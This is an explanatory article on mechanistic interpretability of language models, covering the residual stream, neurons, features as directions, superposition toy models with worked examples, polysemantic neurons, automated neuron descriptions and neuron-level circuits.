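# Neurons and features in large language models: finding them, steering them and removing concepts

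## What are the neurons, activations and features of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A surrounding program picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way, one token at a time. Developers train the network by adjusting its weights, often billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. They design the training but do not write the procedure that the trained network uses to answer a question, and for the most part they do not know what that procedure is.

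Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that procedure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists practical reasons for doing this, including monitoring models for signs of dangerous reasoning, correcting their internal workings, and predicting how they will act in untested situations. A researcher can take the network apart and ask what each piece does, or can start from a concept, such as deception or the French language, and search for the piece that goes with it. Both approaches lead to claims that a particular part of the network stands for a particular concept. The part may be a neuron, which is a single unit that produces one number per token, or a feature, which most researchers take to be a direction in a longer list of numbers.

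### One token's path through a transformer

Today's large language models share a basic design called the transformer. As an example, we can follow "is", the last token of the prompt "The capital of France is", through a transformer.

The model first looks up the token in a table called the embedding, which holds one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The list for "is" becomes the starting point. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), this list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting list and everything the layers so far have added, so it does no processing of its own. What one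 layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which many papers call feed-forward networks. An attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its several heads compares the current token's residual stream with the streams of all tokens up to and including it, and gives each of these tokens a weight, with the weights summing to 1. The head then multiplies each stream by a fixed matrix and adds the weighted sum of the results to the current token's stream. In the example, attention has to carry information about "capital" and "France" to the position of "is", because the stream there would otherwise contain only information about "is". An MLP layer processes each token's stream separately and contains the neurons.

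After the last layer comes the unembedding, which holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026),

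Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)),

where λ(x) is the final stream for the context x and γ(y) is the vector of the token y. "Paris" comes out likely if the stream has ended up pointing along the vector for "Paris".

Because everything enters the stream by addition, the score of "Paris" is a sum of direct contributions from each head, each MLP layer and the original embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out the full sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The sum leaves out indirect effects, such as how a head in layer 3 changes what later layers compute.

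A language model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers that parts of the network produce as they process a token, and they change with the token and its context. When researchers assign a meaning to a neuron or direction, their evidence usually comes from its activations.

### What a neuron computes

Write x for the residual stream at some token. A neuron's activation is

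n = g(w · x + b),

where w is the neuron's own list of input weights, b is a constant (some models leave it out) and g is a nonlinear function. The simplest choice of g, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. So the neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and bends it, and the result is one number for each token. That number then multiplies a second list of weights, v, and the product n × v goes back into the stream. The output of the whole layer is the sum of these products over all its neurons. Ferrando and colleagues describe the input weights as a pattern detector and the output weights as the content that enters the stream when the pattern is present. Many newer models use a gated variant, in which a second weighted sum multiplies the first, but there too each unit yields one number per token.

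There is more reason to expect a single neuron to mean something than a single entry of the residual stream, such as the 212th. Suppose someone rotates the residual stream and adjusts every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate. The network still computes exactly the same function, but each entry of the stream now holds a different number. The network's behaviour therefore gives no reason to expect a concept to line up with any particular entry. Neurons can't be rotated in this way, because the function g acts on each neuron's number separately, and rotating the numbers before g gives a different result from rotating them after it.

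Researchers therefore say that neurons form a privileged basis. The nonlinearity distinguishes their axes from other directions, and training may favour solutions that align concepts with these axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. They add that asking what a neuron means only makes sense in a privileged basis, but that such a basis does not guarantee a clear answer.

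In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times as large as any other, although the rotation argument implies that no coordinate should stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among its 1,280 coordinates. Randomly rotating a version of the trained model barely changed its performance, so the model does not depend on those axes. They also trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and their streams had no outliers. The provisional explanation is that the outliers come from Adam, the training algorithm, because it rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. The outliers therefore seem to be a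 by-product of training and give little reason to label individual coordinates.

### Concepts as directions

If the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, something else in it must represent meaning, and the usual proposal is directions. This idea is older than the transformer. Researchers who worked on word embeddings, an earlier technique that gives each word a fixed vector, found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", as though adding one fixed vector changed a word's gender. The arithmetic is less reliable than this famous example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a set of word embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on one collection of analogies but less than 30% on a larger one.

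*Toy Models of Superposition* treats a feature as a property of the input, such as being in French, and gives each feature its own direction W. When several features are present with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the activation is the sum a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + … The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text, because only the step from the features to the activation has to be linear.

Suppose a stream has two coordinates. Let the direction for "this text is in French" be F = (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "this text is about the past" be P = (0.8, −0.6), both of length 1. If a French passage with some history in it has strength 5 along F and 2 along P, its activation is 5F + 2P = (4.6, 2.8). Each coordinate is a mixture of the two features, so neither coordinate alone stands for French or for the past.

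The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction recovers that feature's strength from the mixture. With F it gives 4.6 × 0.6 + 2.8 × 0.8 = 5, the strength of French, and with P it gives 2. Researchers call this "reading" a feature. A neuron's calculation starts with the same step, so a neuron with F as its input weights responds to French. "Writing" a feature means adding a multiple of its direction to the activation. Neither feature affects the reading of the other here, because F and P are at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions.

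Suppose the network also represents "this text is about cooking" along C = (1, 0). In two dimensions, no third direction can be at right angles to both F and P. C has a cosine of 0.6 with F and 0.8 with P.

| | Activation | French reading | Past reading | Cooking reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French passage about the past | (4.6, 2.8) | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| The same, after adding 3C | (7.6, 2.8) | 6.8 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
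| The original, after subtracting 5F | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The passage has nothing to do with cooking, but its cooking reading is 4.6 because the cooking direction overlaps with the directions for French and the past. Adding 3 units of cooking therefore also raises the French reading by 1.8 and the past reading by 2.4. Reducing the French reading to zero leaves the past reading unchanged but lowers the cooking reading by 3. Real residual streams have far more dimensions, so a very large number of directions can be nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps can be much smaller than in this example. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use this property to represent more features than they have dimensions.

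### How far the linear picture holds

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, compared with 11 in 2023, and they doubt that most researchers in this literature treat the hypothesis as something that could turn out false. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, already has counterexamples. For example, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two openly available language models, represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that it was never meant to cover the feature in question.

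They propose tying each claim to one model, one place in it, one feature and one set of test texts. OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello, shows why the choice of feature matters. Neel Nanda and co-workers tried to recover the board from its residual stream with linear classifiers. They got 62 to 75% of the squares right with the labels "black" and "white", and 99% with "mine" and "yours". The residual stream had a clean direction for a concept slightly different from the one the researchers first tested.

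Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated the idea that each feature has a single dimension with the idea that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A feature with several dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays, can still be linear in the second sense. Olah considers this the deeper property because most interpretability methods would still work with multidimensional features, whereas if features did not combine by addition, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions, such as how to think about weights.

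Researchers partly understand why a network that only learns to predict tokens would represent concepts as directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models (2024)* analyses a simplified mathematical model of text, in which hidden concepts generate the words, and proves that learning the right next-token probabilities leads to linear representations of those concepts. Lee and colleagues point out that this result covers only the last layer, where the token scores are dot products by construction. Experimenters tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained this mismatch.

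### Three claims behind a label

The classifiers in the Othello experiment are linear probes. To build one, a researcher collects activations from texts that have some property and from texts that lack it, then trains a classifier to separate the two groups by a weighted sum of the coordinates. The classifier's weights are a candidate direction for the property. Researchers have found linear representations of space and time in this way, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a probe that separates true from false statements across many topics. High accuracy can mislead because the probe may have learned the task itself. One check is to train a probe on randomized labels and see how accurate it is.

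Even if the probe passes, someone who speaks of "the truth direction" or "the French neuron" may be claiming any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the part responds to the concept. Anthropic distinguishes specificity, the likelihood that the concept is present when the part is active, from sensitivity, the likelihood that the part is active when the concept is present. A neuron that fires only on French, but on just one French sentence in ten, has high specificity and low sensitivity. A researcher who looks only at the texts on which it fires will not see the French sentences it misses.

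A stronger claim is that the model uses the part, meaning that later layers depend on it to produce the output. Probing can't establish this, because a probe only finds correlations. Testing it requires setting the part to zero or adding to it (called steering), then checking whether the output changes as expected from its label. The difference between responding to a concept and being used by the model is large enough to measure. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment (2026)* compared ordinary probes for 50 concepts with probes confined to the directions that most affect later computation. The confined probes detected the concepts about as well and steered the model substantially better. So the ordinary probes had put part of their weight on directions that track a concept but have little effect on later computation.

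The strongest claim is that the part does nothing else. It should respond to no other concept in the input, and changing it should change only the labelled concept in the output. According to Lee and colleagues, Kiho Park and co-workers included the output requirement in their formal version of the linear representation hypothesis. Adding a concept's direction should change that concept in the output and leave alone any other concept that can vary independently of it, as a word's gender can vary independently of its language. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) treats this as an ideal case, which holds when the directions are at right angles under a suitable way of measuring angles. Evidence for the claim is always incomplete, because researchers can test only the other concepts they think of. For example, direction F in the table would pass a check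 against the past but fail one against cooking, so subtracting it to remove French from a model would also remove some of the recipes.

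## Why might a network store more concepts than it has neurons?

Most concepts that help predict text are rare. A minor public figure, for example, may come up less than once in a million tokens, so a neuron reserved for that person would be inactive almost all the time. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks avoid this waste by representing many concepts in a smaller number of dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues describe the result as a small network that noisily simulates a much larger one, in which every concept has its own neuron. Other researchers had already speculated about this, but the paper demonstrated it in small networks and explained when it happens.

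### A network whose features are known

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so nobody can count them and compare the total with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore invented the features. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress this list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

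h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ reads every feature at once, the bias b shifts each reading up or down, and the ReLU removes the negative ones. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In a language model, an important feature would be one that improves the predictions a great deal.

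Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features at right angles and drops the others, however rarely the features are active. With the ReLU, it does the same when the features are always active, but not when they are rarely active. In one experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was active 20% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 10%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In larger versions, the less important features began to share dimensions before the most important ones did.

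The loss shows why the ReLU matters. For the linear network it behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)².

The first sum falls when a feature gets a direction of length 1. The second sum, interference, rises whenever two directions overlap. In the linear network, representing an extra feature always adds at least as much interference as it removes from the first sum. With a ReLU, if feature i alone is active, at strength 1, feature j's error becomes ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². This is zero if the overlap is negative, or if it is positive but too small to outweigh a negative bias. The sparser the features, the more often an active feature is alone, and the less error an overlap causes.

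### Why the change is abrupt

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is on with probability p and otherwise off. If the features have opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, then ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, unless both are on. In that case they cancel and the network misses both, which gives an expected squared error of 2p². If the network instead stores only the first feature and always treats the second as absent, the expected squared error is p. When each feature is on a tenth of the time, the error is 0.02 if they share the dimension and 0.1 if one is dropped.

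No linear function of h can explain more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. So a linear probe can do badly on a feature that a later layer could recover almost perfectly using its nonlinearity.

Elhage and colleagues trained many networks of this size while varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. The obvious solutions are to keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both in opposite directions. Each solution's loss changes smoothly as sparsity and importance vary, but the best solution switches where two loss curves cross. There, the best vector for the second feature jumps from zero length to full length. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with freezing.

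Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, but Kshitij Sachan of Redwood found that the boundaries between solutions look quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, and found that some of the transitions are gradual. He also found a fourth solution, in which two important and fairly common features get nearly the same weight and the network confuses them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) varies the network's width. A narrow network represents some features and drops others, even when all the features are alike. The number it represents grows continuously with width up to a phase transition, beyond which every feature has a direction.

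### The pentagon, worked through

For example, a plane can hold five feature directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart and numbered in order around the circle. The cosine is 0.309 between neighbours and −0.809 between the other pairs, which are 144° apart. A bias of −0.31 is just large enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours. The table shows each feature's reading after the bias is added and before the ReLU, when the active features have strength 1.

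| Active | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | −0.00 | −1.12 | −1.12 | −0.00 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.81 | −1.93 | −0.81 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.12 | 0.31 | −0.12 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 2 only |
| All five | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.31 | nothing |

When a single feature is active, the network outputs only that feature, but the bias reduces its strength to 0.69. The trained networks compensate by making the vectors slightly longer. For example, a vector length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45 would restore a full-strength feature to 1, but a feature with a strength below about 0.3 would still disappear.

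When features 1 and 3 are active together, both read as zero and feature 2, which lies between them, reads as 0.31. If the three stood for French, the past and cooking, a French recipe would register as a text about the past. The sum of directions 1 and 3 is exactly 0.618 times direction 2, so the activation is identical to the one feature 2 would produce alone at that strength, and a better reading method would not help. When all five features are active, their directions add up to zero, as if no feature were present.

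Sparsity makes these failures rare enough to tolerate. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on only 2.3% of inputs, and 90% of the inputs that activate any feature activate just one. If each is active half the time, two or more are active on 81% of inputs, and the pentagon is useless. Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon when the features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time. When they made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement became two opposite pairs, which left out the rare feature.

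The same kinds of shape appeared when they trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions. They measured each feature's share of a dimension as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. In the regular pentagon this is 2/5, since five features share two dimensions. The trained features clustered at such fractions: 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Separate shapes lay at right angles to one another, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its own shape. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry almost too elegant to be true and suspected that some of it was peculiar to their set-up. Shi and colleagues report that a different training objective can produce one large block of overlapping features instead.

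The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. The toy networks tended to put features that occurred together at right angles. With less room, they put these features side by side, and with even less, they merged them into one direction that represented their sum, so neither could be read separately. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, which kept them from interfering with each other.

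### Room in high dimensions

Two random directions typically overlap much less in a high-dimensional space than in two dimensions. In m dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is a sum of m small products, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√m, or about 0.7 in two dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000.

Large overlaps also become very unlikely as the number of dimensions, m, grows. The probability that two random directions have a cosine beyond ±ε is at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so if N²·exp(−mε²/2) is less than 1, at least one set of N directions has no overlap larger than ε. N can therefore reach about exp(mε²/4). With 10,000 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, this is exp(25), or about 72 billion directions. The guarantee is much weaker in narrow models. With 1,000 dimensions and the same tolerance, it gives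 only 12 directions, fewer than the 1,000 that can be exactly perpendicular. Raising the tolerance to 0.2 increases this to about 22,000.

Even if a network stores billions of directions, its features can be read accurately only when relatively few are active at once, because an activation is the sum of all active features and each one disturbs the readings of the others. In 10,000 dimensions, 100 active features with random directions disturb the reading of another feature by about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. If 10,000 are active, the disturbance is about 1, as large as the signal.

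Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from a small number of measurements, makes the limit more precise. Recovering k active features out of n takes a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(n/k). According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear reading that has to work for every combination of k features needs more, roughly in proportion to k². When each feature is active a fixed fraction of the time, k grows along with n. Elhage and colleagues point out that the possible number of features then grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, not exponentially. The network can store more features per dimension when each is active less often. By their formula, cutting each feature's activity from 1% to 0.1% of the time allows nearly seven times as many features.

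### Neurons that compute with shared features

So far h has had no nonlinearity, and therefore no neurons in the sense of the previous section. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, a task that requires the neurons' nonlinearity. On dense data, each neuron handled a single feature. When features were active 1% of the time, many neurons still handled one feature, usually one of the most important, but others were highly polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. Many of the polysemantic neurons had one large weight and several small ones, so they would appear to respond to a single feature to anyone who examined only their strongest activations.

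Computing with features in superposition seems to be harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit that the number of sparse features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m, but that a network of fixed depth can compute at most about m²/log m outputs. This limit applies if the network's weights must be able to implement every task in a certain family of logical tasks, but not if the network is specialised for one task.

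It is also uncertain how readily training finds such computations. Braun and co-workers (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It beat a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and co-workers (2026) traced the advantage to the task's target, which accidentally mixed the features together. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that on the clean task, a network trained with squared error handles half the features and ignores the others. Only a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily produced a shared code, with five to seven neurons for each feature.

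### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated, as one neuron in an image classifier does to cats and cars. Superposition is one explanation, and it requires features to be directions and to outnumber the dimensions. Neurons can appear just as polysemantic when either condition fails.

In the earlier example with French and the past, the two directions were at right angles, but neither lined up with a coordinate axis. If the coordinates were neurons, both would be polysemantic, yet there are only two features in two dimensions and a rotation would separate them perfectly. Shi and colleagues therefore use a definition of superposition based on feature directions rather than neurons. It requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder still recover every feature to within a stated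 error. Rotating the axes doesn't change how much the directions overlap, so a rotated set of perpendicular features is not in superposition.

A neuron's nonlinearity should encourage features to line up with individual neurons, but this effect may be weak. If two features are rare, mixing them seldom causes errors. Lecomte and colleagues showed in simplified models that random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron, and that regularisation or noise during training can keep them there, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

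A network may also store features in a nonlinear code. Suppose one neuron holds the number 37 to record a 3 for one property and a 7 for another. Its activation rises with both properties, but no direction represents the second one alone. Recovering the second property takes several steps of nonlinear calculation, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that networks mostly avoid such codes for that reason, though they leave the question open.

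In a compositional code, the pattern across neurons identifies an item. Four neurons that are each on or off can distinguish 16 items, and each neuron is on for eight of them, which may have nothing obvious in common. Whether this is superposition depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues count each of the 16 items as a feature, so they call it superposition. But if each neuron represents a property that its items share, such as being alive, there are only four features in four dimensions, so there is no superposition. If individual neurons don't represent anything on their own, it may be wrong to look for separate features.

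A neuron may sometimes look polysemantic because the observer doesn't know the single concept it tracks. For example, a neuron that tracked the entropy of a physical system would respond both to a gas being warmed and to two gases mixing, which would seem unrelated to someone who did not know about entropy.

### Evidence from real language models

Elhage and colleagues compared their toy models with what researchers already knew about larger networks. Larger networks often have clean and mixed (polysemantic) neurons in the same layer, as the toy networks did. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, and features in deeper layers, such as a floppy ear, are rarer than the edges detected early on. The first MLP layer of language models is extremely polysemantic, and it may have to make very rare distinctions, such as whether "die" is an English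 or a German word. Superposition predicts a link between rarity and mixing, while a mere rotation of the axes gives no reason to expect one. But nobody measured the rarity of the features directly, and we would also expect a similar trend if rare features put little pressure on a network to separate them.

Later work relies on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) calls the results direct empirical evidence for superposition because the dictionaries contain more interpretable directions than the activations have dimensions. That claim is too strong, since the researcher chooses the dictionary's size before training and the surplus of directions partly results from that choice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that these methods can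 find interpretable features even without superposition, and concludes that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis.

The case is clearest at the model's output. A vocabulary usually has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so their unembedding vectors have to overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses this overlap to explain why wider models predict better. Directions spread evenly over m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. In a toy model with strong superposition, the loss fell in nearly the same proportion. In openly available language models, it scaled as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. Shi and colleagues accept the match as support for this view of the final step. But the analysis treats tokens as the features and does not measure the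 intermediate layers, where researchers look for concepts such as deception or French. The matching exponent also does not prove that interference causes the loss.

Two studies question whether concepts overlap only because space is limited. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that related concepts may overlap because their meanings do, in which case forcing their directions apart could distort them. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of this for a fairly small set of concepts that people had rated. Such overlap is compatible with superposition, but it differs from the basic toy model, in which features are independent and any overlap is pure interference.

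The evidence for superposition is conclusive in toy networks, good at the output of language models and indirect in their inner layers. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes. To demonstrate superposition directly, researchers would have to recover more features from one layer than it has dimensions, and check what those features are without relying on the dictionary used to find them.

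## Do single neurons in language models have one meaning?

Researchers agree that some neurons have one meaning, such as those that fire on French text or on a particular pair of letters, but they disagree about how common these neurons are. In 2023, a team at OpenAI could explain only 1.7% of one model's neurons to a fixed standard. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a member of that team, put the share of neurons with one main job at around 90% in a newer model. Both figures could be right, because the two studies counted different things by different standards.

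### Sentiment, cats and cars

In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. It was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, and its 4,096 units carried their values forward from one character to the next. Their paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reports that one unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the training used no sentiment labels. A threshold on this unit alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network generated reviews with the matching sentiment.

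The "sentiment neuron" became the best-known example of a neuron with one meaning. Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest (2019) re-examined it in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. A classifier did almost as well after they removed the neuron, and a classifier using 100 randomly chosen neurons did better than one using the sentiment neuron alone. The neuron did track sentiment, but much of the rest of the network carried the same information.

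The best-known neuron with several meanings comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described neuron 55 of its layer 4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that it detects something these have in common, because images generated to excite the neuron showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies as separate elements. They also followed a clean car detector into the next layer, where its signal went to several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. In an early form of the superposition hypothesis, they argued that this saves the network a neuron, and that later layers can still tell whether a car or a dog is present as long as the two rarely appear together.

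Researchers usually label a neuron by reading the texts on which it is most active. Tolga Bolukbasi, Adam Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can go wrong in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an early transformer from Google. They looked for patterns in a neuron's strongest examples from each of several collections of text, including Wikipedia and a set of books. The examples from one collection often had an obvious theme, but the same neuron's examples from another collection had a different one, partly because each collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. They found the same problem with directions that combined many neurons.

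### Explaining every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Reading examples by hand is also slow. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to read them instead. They did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

GPT-4 first reads a few short excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation written beside each token, and proposes an explanation, such as "references to movies, characters, and entertainment". It then uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a set of excerpts, without seeing the real activations. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means that the explanation doesn't help predict the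 neuron's activity.

The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or higher, but that the explanations failed to capture the behaviour of the vast majority. The commonly quoted figure of 1.7% is the share of neurons that passed a lower threshold of 0.7, which 5,203 did. At that score, the activations guessed from an explanation account for about half of the variation in the real ones, since 0.7² = 0.49. This test used both the neuron's strongest examples and random text. On random text alone, only 732 neurons passed, or 0.2%. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* likewise describes the 1.7% as the result by the project's most generous measure.

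A low score may mean that the neuron has no single meaning, that it has one GPT-4 missed, or that the explanation is right but too vague to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Explanations that people wrote for the same neurons also scored poorly, so GPT-4's limitations don't fully explain the low scores. But those people worked from the same kind of evidence, so they would also have missed a meaning that is hard to see in a list of top examples.

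Explanations with high scores can also be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Jing Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested some of the project's most confident explanations. It found many errors, and little evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels implied.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, improved the explainer in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). Dami Choi, Vincent Huang and colleagues sampled many candidate descriptions for each neuron, kept the one that best predicted its activations, and trained a smaller model to write descriptions of that quality. They then described all 458,752 neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Better descriptions make a model easier to search, but an accurate description does not show that a neuron has one meaning, because it may list several things.

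*NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of K groups, each with its own concept, and writes a separate explanation for each group. A neuron with K = 1 has one meaning. But K depends on how finely the analyst divides the texts. Legal language could be one group, or it could be split into contracts, statutes and court reports.

### Meanings spread over several neurons

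In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Wes Gurnee, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from concepts instead of neurons. They studied more than 100 properties of text in open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each property, they trained linear probes that could use only k neurons. If accuracy is high at k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the property. If accuracy keeps rising as k grows, the information is spread over several neurons.

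In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to be dedicated to broad properties of the context, such as being in French. In the early layers, many neurons responded to many unrelated word combinations. One neuron might fire on "social security" and on dozens of other phrases. Several such neurons together could still identify "social security" reliably, because each responded to a different set of other phrases. This real language model therefore behaved much like the toy models of superposition.

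Larger Pythia models used fewer neurons to represent each property on average, but the effect of size varied by property. Some properties gained a dedicated neuron as the models grew, others split into narrower properties, and some showed no clear change.

A neuron's role can sometimes be worked out from the model's weights, without looking at the texts that activate it most. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studies attention heads in GPT-2 Small whose attention is spread widely and depends little on content. Using one sample text for calibration, it approximates their combined effect as a linear summary of the surrounding text. This summary reveals first-layer neurons that respond to the kind of text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Because the method starts from the weights, it is less prone to the BERT illusion, but it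 can find only neurons that depend on this summary.

### Tracing a behaviour to about 200 neurons

Neurons might also be good units for explaining how a model produces a particular answer. Researchers call the set of parts behind a behaviour a circuit. Most of them had switched from neurons to the directions found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they expected a circuit of neurons to be too large to understand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

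Their main task was subject–verb agreement. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", the model has to assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Each start is paired with a second version, such as "The parent", for which "is" is correct. Some sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs to choose the circuit and 40 others to test it.

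To choose the neurons, they estimated how much each one contributes to m, the difference between the scores of the two verbs. The estimate is the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the rate at which m changes when that activation changes slightly. For example, if a neuron's activation is 1 on "The parent" and 3 on "The parents", and each extra unit raises m by 0.2, its estimated contribution is 0.4. The circuit consists of the neurons with the largest contributions.

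The test keeps those neurons as they are and sets all the others to their average activation. The result is

faithfulness = (m for the circuit − m with everything averaged) / (m for the full model − m with everything averaged).

If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.95. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, averaging the circuit and leaving everything else alone. The same formula should then give a value near 0. A much higher value would mean that the model has another way to get the answer.

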